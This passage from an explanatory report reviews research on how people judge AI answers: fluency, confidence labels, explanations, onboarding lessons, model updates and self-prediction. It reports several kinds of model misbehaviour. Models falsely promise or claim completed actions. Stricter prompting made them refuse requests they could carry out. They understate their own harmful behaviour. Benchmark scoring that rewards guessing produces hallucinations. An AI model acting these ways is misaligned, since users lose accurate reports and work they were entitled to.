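Finally, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Anthis and colleagues planned it to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents, almost as large as the 6-cent difference between seeing one error and seeing five. The 95% confidence interval around their result runs from roughly 1 cent in the unexpected direction to 4 cents in the expected one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, the extra penalty for an easy failure was about 5 percentage points, which would be worth 2.5 cents in a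 bid for $0.50. An experiment with this much uncertainty would miss a true difference of that size perhaps a third of the time.

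## Fluent answers and displayed confidence

Outside experiments, nobody gives users a summary of an AI system's errors. When users can't check an answer, they can still judge it by how well written it is, how much detail it gives and how sure it sounds. These cues work fairly well for judging people, because it is hard to explain a subject clearly and in detail without knowing it, and someone who bluffs risks their reputation.

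### The price of a confident mistake

In *Developmental shifts in children’s and adults’ use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues tested how much a confident mistake harms a speaker's credibility. In their first experiment, a cartoon character told 296 adults which of two blocks would make a machine play music, and said either that she knew or that she was guessing. Before seeing any evidence, 97% of participants chose her block when she claimed to know, and 79% did when she said she was guessing. An assistant then tried both blocks, and the character's block turned out to be the worse one.

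Later the character returned with two new blocks, and this time she always claimed to know which one worked. When her first block had failed on every try and the other had always worked, participants were less likely to believe her if she had earlier claimed to know than if she had admitted to guessing. When the evidence against her was weaker, the two groups did not clearly differ. In another experiment, two characters were both wrong about the first blocks and then disagreed about the new ones. About 70% of adults sided with the one who had at first said she was guessing.

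A simplified version of Gelpí and colleagues' mathematical model shows why this is reasonable. Suppose people know the answers to half of all yes-or-no questions and guess the rest, getting half of their guesses right. Four out of five people notice when they are guessing and say so. The fifth claims to be sure half the time, whether or not they know the answer. When a stranger claims to be sure, they are right 95% of the time. But someone who claimed to be sure and was wrong must be one of the people who don't notice, and their confident answers are right only 75% of the time. Someone who admitted to guessing and was wrong probably does notice, so their next confident answer has a 97% chance of being right, slightly higher than a stranger's.

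Children learn this gradually. The four-year-olds in Gelpí and colleagues' last experiment did not clearly prefer either informant. In a 2017 study by Tamar Kushnir and Melissa Koenig, four-year-olds accepted new information from someone who had admitted ignorance but not from someone who had been confidently wrong. That distinction is easier, since a person who only says "I don't know" hasn't made a mistake.

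Even adults need to pay attention to make use of such a record. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right once and wrong once. One was sure both times, while the other was unsure when she was wrong. When both then confidently stated further facts, adults believed the witness who had been unsure of her mistake. But adults doing another mental task at the same time believed the witness who had always been sure, as did five- and six-year-olds. Someone who skims a chatbot's answer while doing something else may judge it the same way.

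### Honest non-signals

*Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people can be reasonable when they share our goals, but leaves us open to people who fake confidence. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that a language model can mislead people without faking anything. It writes fluently on any subject because it was trained to produce likely text, and its false statements are as polished as its true ones. Maynard calls features like this fluency "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they don't indicate what they would in a person.

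People discount claims that take no effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim to sell the best coffee in town. Maynard gives several reasons why they may not discount a chatbot's fluency. They can't see how little effort it took, since a person would have needed expertise to write the same page. The chatbot seems to have nothing to gain from them, although the company behind it may. It also answers their particular question, which they would take as a sign of care in a person.

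Maynard's account rests partly on the well-established finding that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process. He cites work by Lisa Fazio and colleagues in which this happened even when participants knew better. But he presents the whole account as a hypothesis that no one has tested directly. He expects the effect to be weaker when users know the subject, compare several sources, or often find out that the system was wrong. He also points out that vigilance is partly learned. People learned to distrust advertising during the twentieth century, and they could learn to ignore fluency too.

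The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, a co-author of *Epistemic Vigilance*, thinks people are more stubborn than gullible. He explained the evolutionary argument in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If speakers could easily mislead listeners, natural selection would favour those who stopped listening. In Mercier's view, people can learn so much from others only because they check what they hear. He thinks the main problem today is that people reject accurate information. For example, most people who distrust vaccines have heard the correct account and didn't believe it.

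But stubbornness protects people only where they already have beliefs, so it won't help a novice who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule. Mercier and Maynard could therefore both be right, Mercier about political propaganda and Maynard about the tax rule.

Recent experiments give some support to both. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports successful persuasion that would be hard to explain if people were generally stubborn. But in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) found that being ready to admit they may be wrong helps people detect attempts to exploit them, even when AI wrote the text. What people say about their trust can also differ from how they react to advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice,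 but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but changed their minds about everyday moral dilemmas equally often after advice from either.

### Calibration and discrimination

Fluency would matter less if users had a better sign of which answers to doubt. A model's confidence could be that sign if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. A model that gives 80% confidence for every answer is calibrated if 80% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which ones to check.

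A source can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident in every right answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. The table compares this pattern with two others, using imagined models that each get 80 of 100 answers right. The user has time to check the 20 answers with the lowest confidence.

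| Stated confidence | Calibrated | AUC | Errors found by checking 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | yes | 0.50 | 4 on average |
| 95% for 80 answers (76 right), 20% for the rest (4 right) | yes | 0.88 | 16 |
| 100% for the right answers, 99% for the wrong ones | no | 1.00 | 20 |

Vafa and colleagues also used the AUC, but here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

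A developer could fix the last model by displaying 0% whenever it reports 99%. Relabelling the first model's scores wouldn't help, because they don't distinguish between answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) note that developers of real systems can often correct calibration after training, but that better discrimination usually requires changes to the model or its training.

Researchers measure poor calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

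Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |*c*ₘ − *a*ₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, *N* is the total number, *c*ₘ is the group's average confidence, and *a*ₘ is the share of its answers that are right. The first two models in the table have an error of zero. The third has an error of about 0.2, because it is 99% confident in 20 wrong answers.

### What people can tell from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether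 its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The 301 participants didn't see these probabilities. Each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Of the participants, 122 read explanations in the models' default style. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Participants' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did little or no better than others.

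Maynard writes that language models have no native equivalent of an expert's sense of where their knowledge ends. These results suggest that the models had some information about which answers were doubtful, but that their explanations conveyed little of it to the reader.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions that were hard for the models, to get a fairly even spread of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so anyone who expected a model to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy. But the choice of questions can't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

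The other 179 participants read answers that began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with 9 words for answers without one. Participants put less trust in answers that expressed uncertainty. But they trusted longer explanations more, although these didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

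Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the judgments where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. In this subset, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No one actually used such a system, but the improvement appeared with all three models.

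Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models don't write this way by default. People who rate answers during training may prefer detailed, confident ones, which teaches models to produce them. Or a model that has already stated an answer may continue with the text that best fits it, much as people find more reasons for a choice after making it.

### When knowing what to doubt doesn't help

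Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They had little knowledge of their own to draw on, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer is more useful to someone who can look up the question or ask an expert, but the experiment didn't test this.

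Li and Steyvers worked out when a model's discrimination helps the person using it. Suppose someone can answer 70% of questions correctly alone, whatever the model's confidence. One model is right 80% of the time and always says it is 80% sure, so they do best by accepting all its answers and getting 80% right. Another model is right 75% of the time, but it is 95% sure of 60 answers in 100 and 45% sure of the other 40, and both figures are accurate. If they accept the 60 and answer the other 40 alone, they get 57 + 28 = 85 right, so the less accurate model helps them more.

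Someone who could answer only 25% correctly alone should accept every answer from either model, so they would do better with the more accurate one, getting 80% right with the first and 75% with the second. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were close to this situation. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. They could partly do this task themselves, and better discrimination by the assistant did improve their decisions.

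### Explanations that persuade

Newer models often show their reasoning, or a summary of it, along with the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

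| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their data only partly support this. The model's full reasoning made people accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation, so none of the explanations increased it.

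Most explanations helped people accept right answers more than they helped them reject wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points, from 54% to 47%. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The participants who saw the full reasoning found it unhelpful for 44% of the answers. They accepted only 36% of those answers, and two-thirds of their judgments about them were correct. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. Confusing reasoning seems to have been a useful warning sign, while clear reasoning was weak evidence that the answer was right. If developers made all reasoning easier to read without making answers more accurate, users could lose this warning.

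Links to sources may help people more than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when an explanation contradicted itself.

### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

An interface can also display the model's confidence directly. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated assistant, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The assistant was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people had solved only about 26% of them alone.

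The label was helpful on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence for wrong advice or low confidence for right advice. The other five had medium confidence. The helpful labels separated right from wrong advice perfectly, and the misleading ones did so in reverse. This is a difference in discrimination, although Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels well calibrated and the misleading ones miscalibrated.

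Participants' accuracy rose after they saw the advice, by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. Fregosi and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people used right advice to correct a mistake, gave the right answer despite wrong advice, or sensibly adjusted their confidence in an answer they shared with the assistant. This share was 0.47 with helpful labels and 0.25 with misleading ones.

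Low confidence in correct advice was especially harmful. Participants with a wrong answer usually accepted the assistant's correct one if its confidence was high, but usually kept their own if its confidence was low. Participants with the right answer mostly kept it when the assistant suggested a wrong one, but gave it up more often if the assistant's confidence was high.

The gap between 20 and 2 points probably overstates what good labels can achieve, because it compares perfect labels with reversed ones. Few real systems are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A comparison with uninformative labels would be fairer. The medium labels come closest to this, and appropriate reliance with them was 0.43, almost as high as with the helpful labels. So misleading labels may have lowered appropriate reliance more than helpful labels raised it. The three kinds of label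 also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the differences could be due to the puzzles.

Participants rated advice as more useful when the assistant sounded sure, giving high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 on a four-point scale and low-confidence advice 1.87. Ratings differed much less between helpful and misleading labels (2.21 and 2.09). A developer who relied on these ratings would have more reason to make an assistant sound confident than to make its confidence informative.

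In a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, people sometimes made better decisions when an AI system displayed more confidence than it should have. That could happen if people react too weakly to a system's advice, just as they change their beliefs about its accuracy too slowly. But exaggerated confidence would also make wrong advice more persuasive. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to give up a right answer when wrong advice sounded confident.

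### When a model's confidence says little

A label can't be more informative than the confidence behind it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to detecting deception. They calibrated its confidence scores, then looked for the best confidence-based rule for choosing between the model's answer and people's answer to each question.

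The model alone got 68.9% right, and the best rule raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's confidence being distributed similarly over right and wrong answers. The confidence scores did contain some information, since their average squared difference from the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was 0.174, compared with about 0.214 for a model that gave every answer 69% confidence. But they were of little use for finding the questions on which people did better. Training can improve the confidence scores a model reports, but changing how they are displayed can't.

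Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant, so people were mainly adopting its right answers and seldom catching its mistakes.

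## Teaching people where a model fails

When a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors, people could instead learn in advance which kinds of question it gets wrong. Workers who sorted objects with the simulated assistant Marvin learned by trial and error where it failed, and researchers have since tried to teach this directly.

### Boundaries that people can learn

In a companion paper, *The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal and colleagues varied the rule behind Marvin's errors, with 25 workers for each version. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

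One worker's record shows how slowly people can learn even a simple rule. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. The worker learned to decline small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones, and needed several more mistakes to realize that colour didn't matter.

Errors also had to follow the rule fairly consistently for workers to learn from them. When Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of those objects and also on 15% of all the others, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round. They may also have had less reason to try. A worker who knew a perfectly consistent rule gained 4 cents from each recommendation they accepted. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside the rule, a worker who knew the rule gained only 1 cent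 on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

Language models are more like this last version of Marvin. They fail on some tasks of nearly every kind, and their users don't have a short list of shapes and colours to choose from.

### Finding regions and describing them

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a method that automatically finds an AI system's strengths and weaknesses and turns them into lessons, which they call onboarding, like the training people get before operating a new machine. The method needs a set of examples, each with the right answer, the system's answer and the answer a person gives alone. It also needs data on whether people who can see the system's answer already use it, because there is little point in teaching them to do what they already do.

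A program first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers. Examples with similar content get similar embeddings. For photographs, Mozannar and colleagues used CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings, so the embedding of a written description is close to those of the photographs it fits.

The algorithm then searches for a region, a neighbourhood of similar examples around a central point *c*. An example with embedding *e* and AI answer *a* is in the region if

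‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*,

where *γ* is the region's radius and *w* contains a weight for each number in the list. The symbol ∘ means that each difference is multiplied by its own weight, so a region can be narrow in some respects and wide in others.

Each region comes with advice either to use the system's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm chooses the region and advice that would prevent the most errors, given how people already use the system. Suppose a region contains 100 photographs, of which people alone judge 60 correctly and the system 85. If people use the system's answer for a random fifth of them, they get 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 60 = 65 right. Advice to use it every time would therefore prevent 20 errors. The region must also be neither too small nor too large, and the advice must suit most of its examples. The algorithm then assumes that people will follow this advice and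 searches for another region where advice would prevent further errors.

Next, a language model reads short descriptions of 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a sentence that distinguishes them. The algorithm then finds the outside example that fits the sentence best and the inside example that fits it worst, and gives both to the language model to revise the sentence. In one case, the region contained photographs of empty highways at night. The first sentence didn't mention that the highways were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After the algorithm supplied a busy city street at night as a counterexample, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

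Each region becomes a lesson. The learner sees the system's answer to one example, gives their own, and finds out whether each was right. They then see the description, the advice, more examples, and how accurate people and the system are in that region. In one lesson, on marketing questions, people had been right 40% of the time and the system 92%, so the advice was to rely on the system. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

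### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light, with help from an object-detection system. In the other, they answered MMLU questions from 14 subjects after seeing GPT-3.5's answer and a one-sentence explanation. Some participants also saw the relevant advice next to each photograph or question.

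| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, lessons and advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and advice on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Another group practised on examples from regions found by an older algorithm, and saw the right answers but no descriptions or advice. This group reached 80.4%, not significantly better than with no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned something from their regions beyond familiarity with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so chance could easily explain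 the difference. More than half of the gain may have come from practising on blurred photographs.

Some of the descriptions were also too vague to use. One described its region as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly any photograph taken from a car.

All participants, with or without lessons, first saw a card that summarized the system's accuracy. For the photographs, the card gave 86% for scenes without traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. Someone trying to find out whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't know which figure applies. The card could instead have given the system's accuracy for each of its answers. If half the photographs contain a light, the system's overall accuracy of 78% implies that it is right about 83% of the time when it reports a light and 74% of the time when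 it reports none.

On the exam questions, the lessons didn't help. The card may be part of the reason, since everyone had already seen on it that GPT-3.5 got 86% of psychology and sociology questions right but only 44% of those on moral scenarios. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often stated that it couldn't answer, and that people were about 20 points less accurate than the model. As in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people who doubted an answer may often have had no better one of their own. Displaying advice without lessons lowered accuracy by about 5 points, which could be due to chance, and added 6 seconds per question.

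### Why lessons about a language model are harder

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the lessons failed on the exam questions. It first checked whether language models' errors form patterns worth teaching. A group of questions counted as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of them wrong. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill they require, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

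Stringham and colleagues note that one rule is easier to learn than five. But someone who followed the rule for GPT-4o perfectly would get no warning of almost nine-tenths of its errors. A lower threshold would cover more errors but also warn people off more correct answers. If errors become more scattered as models improve, lessons about particular subjects or skills will become less useful.

Automatic descriptions were another weak point. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well descriptions matched the known patterns. Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged 3.25 at best, where 3 means a description misses significant details. In most cases, Stringham and colleagues got better descriptions by giving GPT-4o all of a model's mistakes and asking what they had in common. Developers could also write the descriptions themselves from what they learn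 in testing, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes.

Finally, Stringham and colleagues argued that the accuracy of people's answers is the wrong measure, because people can recognize that they shouldn't use a model and still get the question wrong. They asked 20 people (doctoral students in language processing and their friends) whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions, taught them Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 scored higher the second time, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

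Part of this improvement shows only that people remembered the lessons. Choices counted as correct if they agreed with the lessons, and participants were supposed to say they were uncertain on five questions that no lesson covered. They could not have known which questions these were before the lessons, and their score on them rose from 0% to 63%. If these questions made up a quarter of the test, they would have raised the overall score by about 16 points. The overall gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others. The study also had no group that took the test twice without lessons.

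The lessons made people worse at judging the model on some subjects not covered. Participants learned that the model was good at sociology, and many seem to have assumed that it was good at moral scenarios too. Before the lessons, they expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios, and afterwards on only 3. According to Mozannar and colleagues' card, GPT-3.5 got most such questions wrong. The two subjects seem similar to a person, but the model performed very differently on them.

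Other declines are less clearly mistakes. After the lessons, participants became more doubtful about machine learning questions, and this counted against them in the test. But GPT-3.5 got only 43% of questions on that subject right, so the doubt was sensible.

### When an update moves the boundary

Even an accurate lesson can become wrong when the developer replaces the model. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, for whom she still trusts it. If a tenth of her patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the new system is wrong about one in five elderly patients.

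To measure such disruption, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

(cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Higher accuracy limits the damage an update can do but doesn't prevent it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, as Marvin's did, the score can still be as low as 65/80, or 81%. The effect on a particular user depends on whether the new errors are in cases where they had learned to trust the system, so the same update can harm one person and not another.

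Bansal and colleagues calculated the compatibility score for systems that predict whether people will commit another crime, die in hospital or fail to repay a loan. They trained one version of each system on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The second version was always better, but its scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Ordinary updates probably cause less disruption, since few developers start from a system trained on 200 examples.

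Developers can make updates more compatible by penalizing new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues minimize

*L* + *λ* · *D*,

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is the same penalty applied only to examples that the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much those examples count. With *λ* = 1, an error on one of them counts double. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at almost no cost in accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger sacrifice.

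Users of language models often have to relearn where a model fails, because new versions replace old ones. Between two rounds of Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work in 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded GPT-6 Astra. Research takes much longer to publish. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that the experiment with management consultants that introduced the jagged frontier appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026. The experiment's findings describe the limits of GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

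Lessons like Mozannar and colleagues' would take less work to revise than to create, because people's own answers to the examples remain valid when the model changes. The developer could run the new model on the same examples and teach users only the regions where its advice has changed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users about changes to a model so they can adjust their expectations. A list of the tasks on which the new model does worse would help them do this more than its higher average score would.

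### General training for consultants and students

General training in how to use AI should go out of date more slowly than lessons about one model. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested a short form of this training in the experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing a new product, all within GPT-4's abilities. The others analysed figures and interviews to solve a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Within each half, some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering, which is writing instructions for a model.

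| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Within GPT-4's range** | | | |
| Average quality rating | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| **Outside GPT-4's range** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average rating for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

GPT-4 helped consultants with the tasks within its range but made them more likely to get the problem outside it wrong. Consultants who had received the overview did best on the tasks within its range and worst on the problem outside it. On that problem, they were correct 11 percentage points less often than consultants who used GPT-4 without the overview. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point in favour of the overview to 23 points against it. But the overview evidently did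 little or nothing to protect consultants from GPT-4's mistakes. People who learn to get better results from a model may also use it more readily where it fails.

The group of consultants that was most often wrong also wrote the answers rated most coherent. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have had the most confidence in the least accurate group. However, the researchers used only one problem outside GPT-4's range, and chose it for that reason. The experiment shows what can happen when people use a model for something it does badly, but not how often they do so.

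Training that teaches people to question a model's answers may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a brief school workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, which includes judging whether a response is adequate and deciding whether to ask a follow-up question. The students all attended the same school and took the test only two days after the workshop. Class schedules determined who took part, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as science ability.

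The workshop study leaves transfer to new tasks for future research. Mozannar and colleagues tested people on new examples of the same task they had practised. Stringham and colleagues used the same questions before and after their lessons. None of these studies shows that people who learn where a model fails at one task become better at predicting its failures at another.

### Delegation rules and forecasts for single tasks

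People don't have to remember a model's weaknesses if they can turn them into a fixed rule about what to delegate. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach in content moderation. People write down the conditions under which the model may decide by itself. A moderator might let it handle comments that contain certain insults and leave the others to people.

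Suppose such a rule applies to 400 of 1,000 comments, and the model is right about 98% of those but only 85% of the rest. If people check the other 600, the model makes 8 unchecked errors, compared with 98 if it decided on all 1,000. The moderator can test the rule on old comments before using it and again whenever the model changes. But someone still has to find a rule that separates the model's successes from its failures. In a simulation by Mozannar and colleagues, where people judged 80% of the traffic-light photographs correctly, following ten automatically learned rules exactly gave an accuracy of only 82%.

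A forecast for each task could be more precise than a rule. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces a single measure of difficulty with 18 scales for how much a task demands of different abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people think. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales, GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale by following a detailed rubric. A program then learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands the model can handle, and predicts whether the model will succeed on new tasks.

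Rating tasks separately on each ability they require could explain why a model succeeds at some tasks people find hard and fails at others they find easier. A proof may require level 5 in logical reasoning and level 0 in understanding people, while a wedding seating plan requires level 2 in logical reasoning and level 4 in understanding people. A model that can handle level 5 in logic but only level 2 in understanding people would probably succeed at the proof and fail at the seating plan.

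The ratings describe the tasks, not the model, so they remain valid after an update, and a developer would only have to run the new model on tasks that already have ratings. The researchers also tested their predictions on new tasks and benchmarks, which the studies of lessons did not do. But a program made these predictions, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people would struggle to apply 18 scales in their heads. An interface would have to show users the prediction for their own request. It could do so before the model answers, when users have not yet seen a fluent explanation that might persuade them.

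## Training models to signal where they will fail

Users would need less teaching about a model's weaknesses if the model could report them itself. The simplest approach is to ask it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how accurate the answers are for 12 models from six developers, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They measured how each model behaved in nine tests, then asked it to predict its own results. In one test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disputed it, separately for each subject in the MMLU benchmark.

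### What models report about themselves

When the models had only a description of a test, their predictions of their own behaviour were almost unrelated to what they did (an average correlation of 0.04). Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the predictions were just as good (0.28) when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general", and a model's behaviour matched other models' predictions about themselves (0.35) better than it matched its own. The answers therefore seem to come from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The only clear effect of asking a model about itself was that its estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than when the question was about AI agents in general.

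One of the nine tests measured ability in different subjects, which matters most to someone deciding what tasks to give a model. Models' predictions of their own success, made from a description, had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual results. Blandfort and Pawar got a correlation of 0.83 by averaging the other models' results. Models mostly do worse in the same subjects, so other models' scores are a far better guide to a model's weak subjects than its own predictions.

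Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of what it would do, but mainly for the behaviour in those records. The training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

Models can also be wrong about what they can do in the product they run in. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes can't send a reminder the next morning, but it may still promise to. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 such requests, including "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four small open models with no tools, and no information about when they would run, promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of their responses. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though the same model also judged the responses. These figures don't show how often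 chatbots make empty promises in ordinary use, because the researchers found almost no such requests in real chat logs and wrote more than half of them by hand.

A short paragraph telling the small models that they could not act between messages cut their failures nearly in half. The paragraph made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool, because it didn't make them use the tool. Stricter instructions removed most failures, but also made the models refuse many requests they could have carried out. The best results came from a program that compared each reply with the available tools and had the model rewrite any reply that promised more than those tools could do. Such a program doesn't rely on the model to identify its own limits, but it works only for limits that a developer can write down in advance.

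Nobody can list in advance which of a model's factual answers will be wrong. But a model can have useful information about whether a particular answer is right, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, even if its general descriptions of itself are poor. Developers can train it to report that information.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most training and testing discourages models from signaling where they will fail. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

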